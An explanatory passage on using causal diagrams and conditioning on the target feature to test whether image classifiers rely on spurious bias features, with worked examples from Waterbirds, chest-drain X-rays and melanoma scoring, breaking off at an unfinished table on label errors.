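# Causal diagrams of spurious features in classifiers: isolating the effect of a bias feature by conditioning on the target feature

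## What does a causal diagram of a classifier show?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Engineers train most classifiers on examples labeled with the correct class, adjusting the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can learn any pattern that improves the match. Suppose the classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training examples appear in front of water, while most of the landbirds appear in front of trees. A classifier can then get most of the examples right from the scenery alone, but it will misclassify a duck in a wood. The association between scenery and class is a spurious correlation, meaning one that does not come from the relation the classifier should learn. A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects.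 For a classifier, it shows the routes by which the scenery and the output come to vary together, and which of those routes amount to the classifier using the scenery.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, deliberately created this situation in the Waterbirds dataset. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

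| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the Waterbirds test set, half of each class appears on land and half on water. The dataset is still a common benchmark, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) and *SwordBench* (2026).

Labelling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%) and the other 240 wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on the test images, with the four groups weighted by their share of the training set, but only 60.0% in the worst group. A network that used only the background would have scored close to zero in both rare groups, so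 this one had also learned something about birds. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the background and how much from having so few training examples of a rare group.

The *target feature*, T, is the property of the input that the classifier should use, here the look of the bird. The *bias feature*, B, accompanies the target feature in the data but should not determine the output, here the background. The *label*, Y, is the class recorded for the example. It can be mistaken, or coarser than T, as when "waterbird" covers both albatrosses and mallards. The *input*, X, is the image, a grid of pixel values in which bird and background are mixed. The *prediction*, Ŷ, is the classifier's output, either a score or a chosen class.

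A trained classifier's predictions can vary with the background even if the classifier doesn't use it, so a table of predictions by background doesn't by itself show whether it does. Suppose a classifier recognises every bird correctly. On the Waterbirds training images, it outputs "waterbird" for 1,057 of the 1,241 images with water in them (85%) and for 56 of the 3,554 images with land (under 2%). This difference comes entirely from the dataset's builders placing most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) states that a network's prediction and a feature of the input can be statistically dependent even though the network does not use the feature.

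### Arrows, paths and conditioning

An arrow from A to B in a causal diagram means that A is a direct cause of B. Forcing A to different values therefore changes how likely B is, with all else held constant (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). The arrows never form a loop. Leaving out an arrow asserts that there is no direct effect. Data alone seldom determine which arrows belong in the diagram, and Bulbulia (2024) insists in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* that whoever draws it asserts both the arrows and the gaps, and needs expert knowledge of the system to do so.

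Three variables connected in a row by two arrows can form a chain, a fork or a collider, and Castro and colleagues illustrate each with sunlight. In a *chain* (sunlight → damage → cancer), sunlight damages skin cells and the damage leads to skin cancer. Sunlight and cancer are correlated, but among people with equal damage, knowing how much sun each has had gives no further information about cancer. In a *fork* (damage ← sunlight → vitamin D), one variable causes two others. People with more vitamin D tend to have more damaged skin, though neither affects the other, and the association disappears among people with equal sun exposure. In a *collider* (sunlight → damage ← genetic predisposition), two causes share an effect. Sunlight and predisposition are unrelated in the general population but related among people with damaged skin, because someone who has damage despite staying indoors is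 more likely to have the predisposition.

*Conditioning* means comparing only cases that share the same value of a variable, as with the people of equal exposure above. A *path* is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. As the sunlight examples show, a path with no collider is open, so it carries association between its ends, and conditioning on any variable in the middle closes it. A collider closes a path, but conditioning on the collider, or on anything it causes, removes that obstacle. If every path between two variables is closed, they are independent. The notation A ⊥ C | B means that once B is known, A gives no further information about C.

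A *backdoor path* from one variable to another starts with an arrow into the first. For example, the path vitamin D ← sunlight → damage explains why vitamin D predicts skin damage even though, in this diagram, vitamin pills don't harm the skin. Researchers distinguish prediction from effect with a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(damage | vitamin D = high) is the probability of skin damage among people who happen to have high vitamin D. P(damage | do(vitamin D = high)) is the probability of skin damage if somebody set everyone's level high and left all the other mechanisms unchanged. Setting a variable this way is called an *intervention*. In the diagram, an intervention deletes the arrows that point into the variable, which removes its backdoor paths.

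P(Ŷ = waterbird | B = water) is the share of images with water backgrounds that the classifier labels as waterbirds. P(Ŷ = waterbird | do(B = water)) is the share it labels as waterbirds after every bird in the dataset is pasted onto water. For a hypothetical classifier that recognises every bird, the conditional probability is 85% on water and under 2% on land. Under the intervention, it is 23% on both backgrounds, because 1,113 of the 4,795 birds are waterbirds whatever is behind them. For a classifier that uses only the background, the probability is 100% on water and 0% on land, with or without the intervention. The two classifiers therefore have similar conditional probabilities, although the background has no effect on the first and completely determines the predictions of the second.

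### The diagram of a classifier

In the diagram, a common cause C has an arrow to the target feature T and another to the bias feature B. In ordinary wildlife photographs, C could be where the photographer stood, since a lake shore has both ducks and water. T and B each have an arrow to the input X, because the bird (T) and the scenery (B) both determine pixel values. The only arrow into the prediction Ŷ comes from X, because the classifier receives only the image.

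Two open routes connect B with Ŷ. The *bias pathway*, B → X → Ŷ, carries the background's effect on the output. The backdoor path, B ← C → T → X → Ŷ, carries an association that the background does not cause. Pictures with water are more likely to show a waterbird, and the classifier responds to the waterbird. The last part of this path, T → X → Ŷ, is the *target pathway*, which a good classifier should use. The correlation between B and Ŷ combines both routes. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) draws almost the same graph, with the label in place of T and the network's internal features in place of Ŷ. It points out that training strengthens the backdoor path by pushing the network to carry as much information about the label as it can. Because T lies on the backdoor path, conditioning on T is a natural way to try to block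 that path.

The input X is a collider on the path B → X ← T, which is therefore closed, but an ordinary link in the chain B → X → Ŷ. Because Ŷ is an effect of X, conditioning on Ŷ can open the closed path. An auditor who looks only at images the classifier labelled "waterbird" may therefore find that bird and background are associated in those images, even if they are unrelated in the full set.

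When the recorded label Y comes from outside the image, as a biopsy result does, a separate arrow runs from T to Y. When an annotator assigns the label by looking at the image, the arrow runs from X to Y. Castro and colleagues suggest a simple check, which is to ask whether editing the image before the label was recorded could have changed the label.

The diagram has no arrow from B to T or to Y, so it assumes that B affects neither of them in the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) shows where this assumption fails. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing the director's name doesn't change the sentiment, so the name can serve as a bias feature. The word "not" also correlates with certain labels, partly because the paid writers of one widely used kind of dataset tended to produce contradictions by negating a sentence.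 But "not" changes what a sentence means, so even a perfect reader has to take it into account. Reimers and colleagues give an example from outside language, a system that predicts absence from work, where a designer might want to disregard sex. The diagram does not fit this case because sex affects absence through pregnancy.

The diagram has to separate training from use. During training, the data shape the weights. If B is correlated with Y in the examples, weights that respond to B reduce the training error, and nothing in the procedure discourages them. After training, the weights stay fixed. The arrow from X to Ŷ is then a known function, Ŷ = f(X), which anyone with access to the program can run on any image, including an edited one. The other arrows stand for assumptions about how the world and the photographers produce images. For this reason, *Generative causal explanations of black-box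 classifiers* (2020) recommends that a diagram meant to explain a classifier should contain a causal link from the input to the output, and should end in the classifier's output rather than the true class.

The correlation that shaped a classifier's weights may be absent from the data later used to examine it. In the Waterbirds test set, the background gives no information about the class of bird, so there is no association along the backdoor path, but any bias pathway the network learned remains. Whether the background B changes the output Ŷ therefore depends on the trained function and on how backgrounds enter images. B changes the output if P(Ŷ | do(B = b)) differs between two values of b.

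### How the two features become associated

T and B may be associated because of the common cause C, because of how the sample was selected, or because T directly affects B. In all three cases, the non-causal route from B to the prediction passes through T. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) treat the three cases together, using a model where the class produces the input, and conclude that a single independence condition can handle all three.

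Their example of a common cause is age in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Older people are more likely to have the disease, and their brains also shrink for reasons unrelated to it. Here C is age, T the marks of the disease and B the general shrinkage. According to *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, a classifier that relies on shrinkage is likely to do worse on younger patients who have Alzheimer's and on older people who do not. The common cause can also be administrative, such as the site where patients are scanned. Castro and colleagues imagine a research team that scans mostly younger men on a high-resolution machine, while ordinary clinics scan older men on lower-resolution ones. The site then influences both image quality and the risk of prostate cancer, and a model could learn to predict risk from image quality.

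Selecting data on a collider, a variable that two others both cause, creates an association between those causes. Kavak and colleagues give the example of hospital admission. If a risk factor and a disease each lead to admission, the two are associated among inpatients even if they are unrelated in the general population. Every dataset drawn only from inpatients is conditioned on admission, usually unintentionally.

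DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied an extreme case. Like several earlier groups, they combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a public collection gathered largely from scientific publications (408 radiographs) with X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital's archive (112,120). An image entered the dataset only if it had one of these two combinations of disease status and source, so inclusion was a common effect of the two. One can equally well draw the source as a common cause, and DeGrave and colleagues describe the problem as confounding. Under either diagram, anything that differed between the sources predicted the disease perfectly, even the style of the letters that mark left and right on the film. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from elsewhere.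 This dataset also lacked *overlap*, the condition that every value of the bias feature occurs with every value of the target feature. Waterbirds barely meets this condition, with 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

The remaining possibility is that T causes B. Reimers and colleagues note that dermatologists sometimes draw a scale beside a skin lesion they suspect is malignant. The scale is then in the picture because of how the lesion looks. The backdoor path is B ← T → X → Ŷ, which doesn't require C. The target feature also affects the output through the bias feature, along T → B → X → Ŷ, so Kavak and colleagues class such a bias feature as a mediator. Waterbirds strictly belongs here too, because its builders chose each background based on the bird's class.

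Chest drains are the best documented medical example. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing network. The pneumothoraces it missed very often had no drain, although 80% of those in the test set had one. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. The patients without a drain are the untreated ones, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. The gap doesn't quite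 prove that the network used the drain, since a treated pneumothorax may also look different from an untreated one.

Later work strongly supports that reading. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known difference in performance between men and women on the same task. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes, and the difference was no longer significant once the samples were balanced for drains. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. Its AUC was 0.995 on patients who had both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither. On patients who had only one of the two, it fell to 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This means that if one patient had only a drain and another had only a pneumothorax, the network gave the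 higher score to the patient with the drain about 77% of the time. Classifiers built on large pretrained medical image models did better overall but still depended on drains. One of them overestimated the probability of pneumothorax when a drain was present and underestimated it when there was none.

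## Why does conditioning on the target feature isolate the bias pathway?

A network that scores chest X-rays for pneumothorax may give higher scores to patients with a drain merely because those patients are more likely to have a pneumothorax. That explanation doesn't apply within a group of patients who all have a pneumothorax. If scores in that group still differ between patients with and without a drain, then the drain, or something that accompanies it, affects the output. The same reasoning works for any bias feature B and target feature T, under several assumptions.

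In the causal diagram, association can pass between B and the prediction Ŷ along two paths:

- the bias pathway, B → X → Ŷ
- the backdoor path, B ← C → T → X → Ŷ

A path from B to Ŷ can go directly to X or pass through C and T first. These are the only two paths, because every path must end with X → Ŷ and only B and T have arrows into X.

### Closing one path and leaving the other open

On the backdoor path, C is the middle of a fork, and T and X are each the middle of a chain. None of them is a collider, so conditioning on T blocks the path. Once we know that a picture shows a waterbird, the water in it gives no further information by this route. The only variable in the middle of the bias pathway is X, so conditioning on T leaves that pathway open.

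Conditioning can also open paths, and fixing T would do so if T were a collider or an effect of one. The only arrow into T comes from C, and neither X nor Ŷ affects T, so no new path opens. These checks amount to the *back-door criterion* from Pearl's (1995) *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. It requires that the variables we condition on include no effect of B and block every back-door path from B to Ŷ.

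The common cause C also meets the criterion. If age were the only common cause and the dataset recorded it, comparing brain scans of people of the same age would also separate general shrinkage from the marks of Alzheimer's disease. But often nobody knows what C is. Conditioning on T works however the association arose, because the non-causal route always passes through T. For example, if the sample was selected on a common effect S, the route is B → S ← T → X → Ŷ. Selection opens this route at S, but conditioning on T blocks it. Conditioning on the image X would block the bias pathway as well as the non-causal route, because X lies on both. Identical images always get the same output, so there would be no difference in output to measure.

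### From a blocked path to an equation

Blocking the backdoor path makes an interventional probability equal to an ordinary conditional one:

P(ŷ | do(b), t) = P(ŷ | b, t)

Lower-case letters stand for particular values. The left side is the probability of output ŷ among images with target feature t when we set the bias feature to b. The right side is the share of images with output ŷ among those observed to have both t and b, which we can count in a labeled dataset.

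The equation follows from writing out the joint probability of all five variables. In a diagram without loops, and with no common causes left out, this is the product of one factor for each variable, conditional on its direct causes:

P(c, t, b, x, ŷ) = P(c) · P(t | c) · P(b | c) · P(x | t, b) · P(ŷ | x)

As Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains, an intervention removes the factor of the variable that it sets and leaves the others alone. Setting B to b removes P(b | c):

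P(c, t, x, ŷ | do(b)) = P(c) · P(t | c) · P(x | t, b) · P(ŷ | x)

Adding up over all values of c turns the first two factors into P(t). Adding up over all images x then gives

P(t, ŷ | do(b)) = P(t) · Σₓ P(x | t, b) · P(ŷ | x)

where Σₓ means the sum over images. B does not affect T, so P(t | do(b)) is the same as P(t), and dividing by it leaves only the sum. Treating the original product in the same way gives P(t, b) multiplied by the same sum, and dividing by P(t, b) again leaves only the sum. The two sides of the equation are therefore equal. The factor P(b | c), through which the backdoor association entered, has dropped out of both.

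A shorter derivation uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). Rule 2, which Pearl (2012) calls "action/observation exchange" in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, lets us replace do(b) with an observed b if B and Ŷ are independent given T in a modified diagram that lacks the arrows out of B. Without B → X, only the backdoor path remains, and T blocks it. The derivation is even simpler when T is the only direct cause of B, as in Waterbirds, because Pearl shows in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* that once we know the values of a variable and its direct causes, it makes no difference whether the variable arose naturally or someone set it.

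The effect of the bias feature over the whole population is the average over the values of t:

P(ŷ | do(b)) = Σₜ P(ŷ | b, t) · P(t)

The raw conditional probability is also an average of the same quantities:

P(ŷ | b) = Σₜ P(ŷ | b, t) · P(t | b)

The raw and interventional figures differ only in their weights. In the raw figure for images with water, the weight on waterbirds is their share of those images, which is large. In the interventional figure, the weight is their share of the whole dataset, for both backgrounds.

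### What the derivation assumes

Leaving c out of the factor P(x | t, b) assumes that the common cause affects the image only through T and B. Suppose one hospital inserts more drains than others and also has an older X-ray machine. The hospital then affects the image directly, so the path B ← C → X → Ŷ stays open even among patients who all have a pneumothorax. A network that responds to the look of the older machine's images would appear to respond to drains. Holding the hospital fixed as well as T would close this path, if the dataset recorded where each scan came from.

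Replacing P(t | do(b)) with P(t) assumes that the bias feature does not change the target feature. This assumption holds for the background in a photo of a bird, but not for the word "not" in a film review.

When we remove one factor and keep the rest, we assume that *the intervention does not change the other mechanisms*. In particular, a picture whose background we set must look like one that came with that background. If the editing leaves a visible seam around the bird, the network may respond to the seam.

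Dividing by P(t, b) requires every combination of target and bias features to occur in the data, a condition called *overlap*. The COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues studied had no overlap, so conditioning cannot separate the disease from the source of the X-rays there. When a combination is rare, the equation still holds but the estimate is imprecise. For example, the Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so an output rate of 75% for that group has a standard error of about six percentage points.

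The derivation also assumes that the dataset records T itself, correctly and in enough detail. A class label may be wrong or too coarse, and conditioning on it then leaves the backdoor path partly open.

Finally, P(ŷ | x) stands for a fixed function, and estimating its behavior requires images that were not used in training. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Comparing its predictions across backgrounds within each class would therefore have shown a gap of zero on those images, and so no dependence on the background, even though its accuracy was much lower in the worst group of test images.

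These assumptions deserve more attention than the algebra because observational studies usually can't test them. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl calls this the basic limitation of the approach. The problem is especially bad for the classifier's diagram, which allows any pattern of association among T, B and Ŷ, so a dataset that records only these three variables can't contradict it.

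### Two classifiers with similar raw gaps

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose half of all images have the target feature (T = 1) and half don't (T = 0). The bias feature (B) is present in 90% of the images with T = 1 and 10% of those with T = 0. Two classifiers answer "yes" or "no" to each image. The first ignores B, and the second uses both features.

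| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" rate when T = 1, B = 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "Yes" rate when T = 1, B = 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "Yes" rate when T = 0, B = 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "Yes" rate when T = 0, B = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Raw gap across B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gap across B within each value of T | 0 | 0.20 |

An example with 2,000 images shows where the raw gaps come from. Of the 1,000 images with the bias feature, 900 also have the target feature and 100 don't. The first classifier outputs "yes" for 810 of the 900 and 10 of the 100, a rate of 0.82. Of the 1,000 images without the bias feature, 100 have the target feature and 900 don't. The classifier outputs "yes" for 90 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, a rate of 0.18. The raw gap is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, even though the classifier doesn't use the bias feature. For the second classifier, the same calculation gives 0.885 −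 0.165 = 0.72.

The two classifiers have similar raw gaps, but within each value of T, the first has a gap of zero and the second a gap of 0.20 (0.95 − 0.75 when T = 1, and 0.30 − 0.10 when T = 0). Averaging over the two values of T with equal weights gives the effect of an intervention. The second classifier would answer "yes" to 62.5% of images if we added the bias feature to every image, and to 42.5% if we removed it from every image. The first would answer "yes" to half of the images in both cases.

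Raw gaps can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. A third classifier, less accurate than the other two, might have "yes" rates of 0.85, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.15 in the order of the table. Its gap within each value of T is 0.20, so it depends on B as much as the second classifier does. But its raw gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, smaller than that of the classifier that ignores B, because it responds less to the target feature and so less association reaches its output by the backdoor path.

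The raw gap also depends on which images the auditor uses. On a test set where the bias feature is equally common with and without the target feature, the raw gaps of the first two classifiers would be 0 and 0.20, the same as their gaps within T. If the correlation were reversed, so that only 10% of the images with T = 1 had the bias feature, the second classifier's raw gap would be 0.365 − 0.685 = −0.32. The bias feature would then appear to make "yes" less likely, although adding it makes "yes" more likely for both values of T. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The four "yes" rates in the table, and therefore the gaps within T, are the same in all these test sets.

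### Fixing the bias feature instead

The diagram is symmetrical in T and B, so the argument also works the other way round. T reaches the prediction by the target pathway, T → X → Ŷ, and has a non-causal association with it along T ← C → B → X → Ŷ. Conditioning on B blocks the second path and leaves the first open:

P(ŷ | do(t), b) = P(ŷ | t, b)

In the table, the second classifier's gap across T is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 when the bias feature is present and 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 when it is absent. The raw gap across T is 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81, which overstates the effect of T. The overstatement would be larger for a classifier that used only the bias feature. Its raw gap across T would be 0.80 and its accuracy 90%, but its gap would be zero with B held fixed.

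A classifier can pass the main comparison even if it ignores the target feature. For example, one that answers "yes" to every image has no gap across B within either value of T. The mirror comparison reveals this failure because the classifier has no gap across T either.

When T causes B, as when a pneumothorax leads to a drain, the path T → B → X → Ŷ is causal, so fixing B removes part of T's effect along with any non-causal association. This leaves the *controlled direct effect*, which Pearl defines in The Do-Calculus Revisited as the change in an outcome when we change the cause and hold the intermediate variable at a set value. For an X-ray classifier, this effect is the quantity of interest. It measures how much the network responds to the air in the chest when the presence of a drain stays the same.

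### Reichenbach's principle and the test built on it

In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020) proposed applying this comparison to trained networks. They arrived at it through the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and conditioning on that cause removes the correlation (*The Direction of Time*, 1956).

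The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's own example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights. They eat at the same restaurants, and on 10% of nights the food is tainted. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. When the food is tainted, both are ill 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and when it isn't, 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so for someone who knows whether the food was tainted, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's.

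Reimers and colleagues turned the principle into an argument by elimination. Their model of deep learning has two functions. A training function takes a set of labeled examples, with some randomness, and returns the network's weights. An inference function takes the weights and a new input and returns a prediction. Around these they place six variables:

- the ground truth, meaning the distributions from which the examples of each class come
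- the training set, drawn from the ground truth
- the weights, computed from the training set
- the feature under test, which belongs to a new example drawn from the ground truth
- the remaining features of the same example
- the prediction, computed from the weights and some of the features

This model divides the image into the tested feature and everything else, instead of including the image itself as a variable. The open question is whether an arrow runs from the tested feature to the prediction.

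Reimers and colleagues then suppose that the tested feature and the prediction are statistically dependent. By Reichenbach's principle, either one causes the other or something causes both. The prediction can't cause the feature, because the network computes the prediction afterwards. The only variable in the model that could cause both is the ground truth, and conditioning on it rules out that explanation. If the feature and the prediction are still dependent, the feature must be a cause of the prediction. In the notation used here, with the tested feature as B, the network uses the feature if Ŷ ⊥ B | T fails. They call such a feature "relevant". The test needs only the feature's values, the classes and the outputs, not the network's weights.

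### The box and the cross

To check the method, the researchers needed a network whose inner workings they could interpret. They generated small images of either a box or a cross in light and dark pixels, and added random noise to every pixel. Seven patterns, each two pixels by three, occur in every box image and in no cross image, so any one of them is enough to tell the classes apart.

The network had a single filter, or kernel, the same size as the patterns. It slid this filter over the image and kept the strongest response, so it could learn only one pattern. The network had seven weights, six for the filter and one constant. After training on 10,000 images, it classified all the test images correctly, and the filter's weights showed which pattern it had learned.

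Reimers and colleagues measured how strongly each of the seven patterns appeared in every image and compared these measurements with the network's output. They first computed r², the share of the variation in the output that a straight-line relation with the pattern's strength accounts for. They then tested whether the two were still correlated among images of the same class. The p-value of this test is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two were actually uncorrelated.

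| Pattern | r² with the output | p-value, given the class | Matches the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.608 | No |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.980 | No |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.949 | No |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.384 | No |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.422 | No |
| 7 | 0.978 | 0.793 | No |

All seven patterns predicted the output almost perfectly, with r² of at least 0.978, so correlation could not show which one the network used. After conditioning on the class, only the pattern in the filter remained dependent on the output.

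The experiment is a clear demonstration, but an easy case. It used one tiny network with a known linear relation between pattern and output, which allowed a simple correlation test. It also avoided the overlap problem in a way that many real cases can't. Every box contains all seven patterns and no cross contains any, so a yes-or-no record of a pattern's presence would never vary within a class, and the test could not have measured a correlation. The test worked because noise made each pattern slightly stronger or weaker from image to image, and the network's score varied with the strength of the pattern it used. A dataset that records only whether a chest drain or a water background is present doesn't capture this kind of variation.

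### The features left out of the test

The argument by elimination depends on how Reimers and colleagues define the remaining features, which is as all those independent of the tested one. Since the class influences both the tested feature and the remaining ones, this must mean independent among images of the same class. They use this definition because some features cannot be told apart. For example, if a network computes its output from the cube of a quantity, it is equally correct to say that it uses the quantity or its cube. Both therefore test as relevant, as does any larger feature that contains the one in use.

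Calling the cube of a relevant quantity relevant does little harm, but the assumption causes more trouble when two distinct features tend to occur together within a class. Suppose that patients with a chest drain also tend to have heart-monitor leads, and that a network responds to the leads and not to the drain. Among patients with a pneumothorax, its scores would still be higher for those with a drain, so the test would find the drain relevant. The leads play the same role here as the older X-ray machine did in the earlier example. It is therefore safest to treat a positive result as evidence that the network uses the tested feature or something that accompanies it within the class. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether untreated patients are at risk, but it isn't enough for an engineer who plans to erase drains from the training images.

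Reichenbach's principle can fail when observations are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Elliott Sober's example of the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London, which have both risen for centuries. The two are correlated across years but need no common cause, because successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Successive frames of one video are not independent draws either, so a test that treated them as independent images could find dependence where there is none.

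Reichenbach's principle and the rules for reading independence off a diagram let us infer a causal connection from dependence. Inferring from independence that there is no connection requires the further assumption that effects don't cancel out, which is called *faithfulness*. For example, a classifier might be 20 points more likely to answer "waterbird" over water if the bird faces left, and 20 points less likely if it faces right. If equal numbers of birds face each way on both backgrounds, the gap within the class is zero, even though the background affects the output for every bird. Exact cancellation is improbable, but partial cancellation isn't, and in a small sample it may be enough to hide the dependence. The high p-values for the six unused patterns would be weak evidence by themselves, but they are convincing because the filter's weights independently confirm the result.

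Two years later, Seo and colleagues derived the same criterion by blocking the backdoor path, without appealing to Reichenbach. They apply it to the network's internal features instead of its output. This is stricter because those features can carry information about the background that the last layer ignores. In practice, both papers hold the example's recorded class fixed as a stand-in for the target feature.

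## When is the class label a good enough stand-in for the target feature?

Few datasets record the target feature T. A hospital archive lists which patients had a pneumothorax, but usually not how large it was. Most researchers therefore hold the label Y fixed instead and test whether Ŷ ⊥ B | Y.

Fairness research calls this condition *equalized odds*. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines it as independence between the prediction and a protected attribute, such as race, given the true outcome; here the protected attribute takes the place of B. For a yes-or-no prediction, equalized odds means that groups have equal true positive rates (the share of actual positives that get a "yes") and equal false positive rates (the share of actual negatives that get a "yes"). Results about equalized odds therefore apply to tests for bias features.

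In the diagram, Y is an effect of T and does not lie on the backdoor path B ← C → T → X → Ŷ. Conditioning on Y blocks that path only to the extent that Y pins down T. Suppose a classifier ignores the bias feature, and the label depends only on T and random error. Among examples with label y and bias feature b, the probability of output ŷ is then

P(ŷ | b, y) = Σₜ P(ŷ | t) · P(t | b, y)

This can vary with b only if P(t | b, y) does. The label is therefore good enough when, within each class, the target feature has the same distribution for every value of the bias feature, that is, when T ⊥ B | Y. This holds whenever the label completely determines T.

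A coarse label can also meet the condition. In Waterbirds, the background depends only on the class, so an albatross should be no more likely than a mallard to appear on water, even though the label doesn't distinguish them. In ordinary photographs, mallards appear on park lawns much more often than albatrosses do. If a classifier recognized albatrosses more easily than mallards in such photographs, its average score for waterbirds would be higher over water, even if it ignored the water.

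### Severity within a diagnosis

Suppose that a classifier scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, and that an auditor wants to know whether it uses signs of the patient's age, such as wrinkles. Among the melanoma cases, 80% of older patients and 40% of younger patients have severe lesions. The classifier reads only severity. It gives severe lesions a score of 0.9 and mild ones 0.6. The mean scores of the melanoma cases are:

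- older patients: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
- younger patients: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

The auditor finds a gap of 0.12 across age within the diagnosis, although the classifier does not use age. Severe lesions score 0.9 in both age groups and mild ones score 0.6, so the gap disappears when the auditor holds severity fixed. The gap equals the difference between the age groups in how common severe lesions are (0.8 − 0.4) multiplied by the difference in score between severe and mild lesions (0.9 − 0.6). If the clinic flags every score above 0.7, the classifier catches 80% of the older patients' melanomas and 40% of the younger patients', a large violation of equalized odds.

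The same leak can hide a real dependence on age. Suppose another classifier also uses severity but subtracts 0.12 from the score of every older patient. The mean score is then 0.72 in both groups, so comparing means within the diagnosis shows no gap. With severity held fixed, the gap is −0.12.

Melanoma severity differs with age, but not always in the same direction. *Impact of aging on host immune response and survival in melanoma* used American registry data on 304,476 patients. Among tumors with a recorded thickness, 9% of those in patients over 65 were more than 4 mm thick, compared with 4% in patients aged 45 or under. *Clinical-histological characteristics and therapeutic management of primary cutaneous melanoma in elderly patients* studied 431 patients and found ulceration in 17.8% of melanomas at age 65 and over, compared with 8.8% below 65. But at the single clinic studied in *Dermoscopy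 of Melanoma According to Age Groups*, the 36 patients under 40 had thicker tumors, averaging 1.05 mm compared with 0.41 mm in older patients. An auditor would have to measure severity in the dataset at hand to know even the sign of the leak.

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *presentation disparity* for cases where groups show different signs of the same underlying condition. Its example is ultrasound, where clinics in different places refer patients for scans at different stages of a disease. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that if inputs within a class have the same distribution in every group, any model that does not receive group membership as an input satisfies equalized odds, even if some classes are more common in some groups. If that distribution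 differs between groups, as it does under a presentation disparity, even the best possible model can violate equalized odds. The paper's simulations agreed with both results.

A finer label, such as melanoma recorded in several grades of thickness, reduces the remaining dependence between age and score but may not eliminate it. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* that when three related variables follow a joint normal distribution and two of them are independent given the third, those two become dependent again if the third is available only in bins, for any finite number of bins. Under these conditions, if age and score were independent given exact thickness, they would still be correlated within each grade.

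Sun and colleagues also propose a correction that estimates the correlations between the underlying variables from how often the recorded values are above average together, then uses those estimates to test for independence. The method wastes data by reducing each binned variable to two levels, and *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) proposes a replacement. The 2024 correction also assumes that the underlying variables are jointly normal after rescaling, which may not hold for a patient's age, a lesion's severity and a network's score.

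### Errors in the labels

A label can also be wrong. Take the invented dataset of 2,000 images from the previous section, where the bias feature is present in 90% of the images with the target feature and 10% of those without it. The first classifier does not use the bias feature, and it outputs "yes" for 90% of images with the target feature and 10% of the rest. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of all images at random.

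| Images labeled positive | With the bias feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
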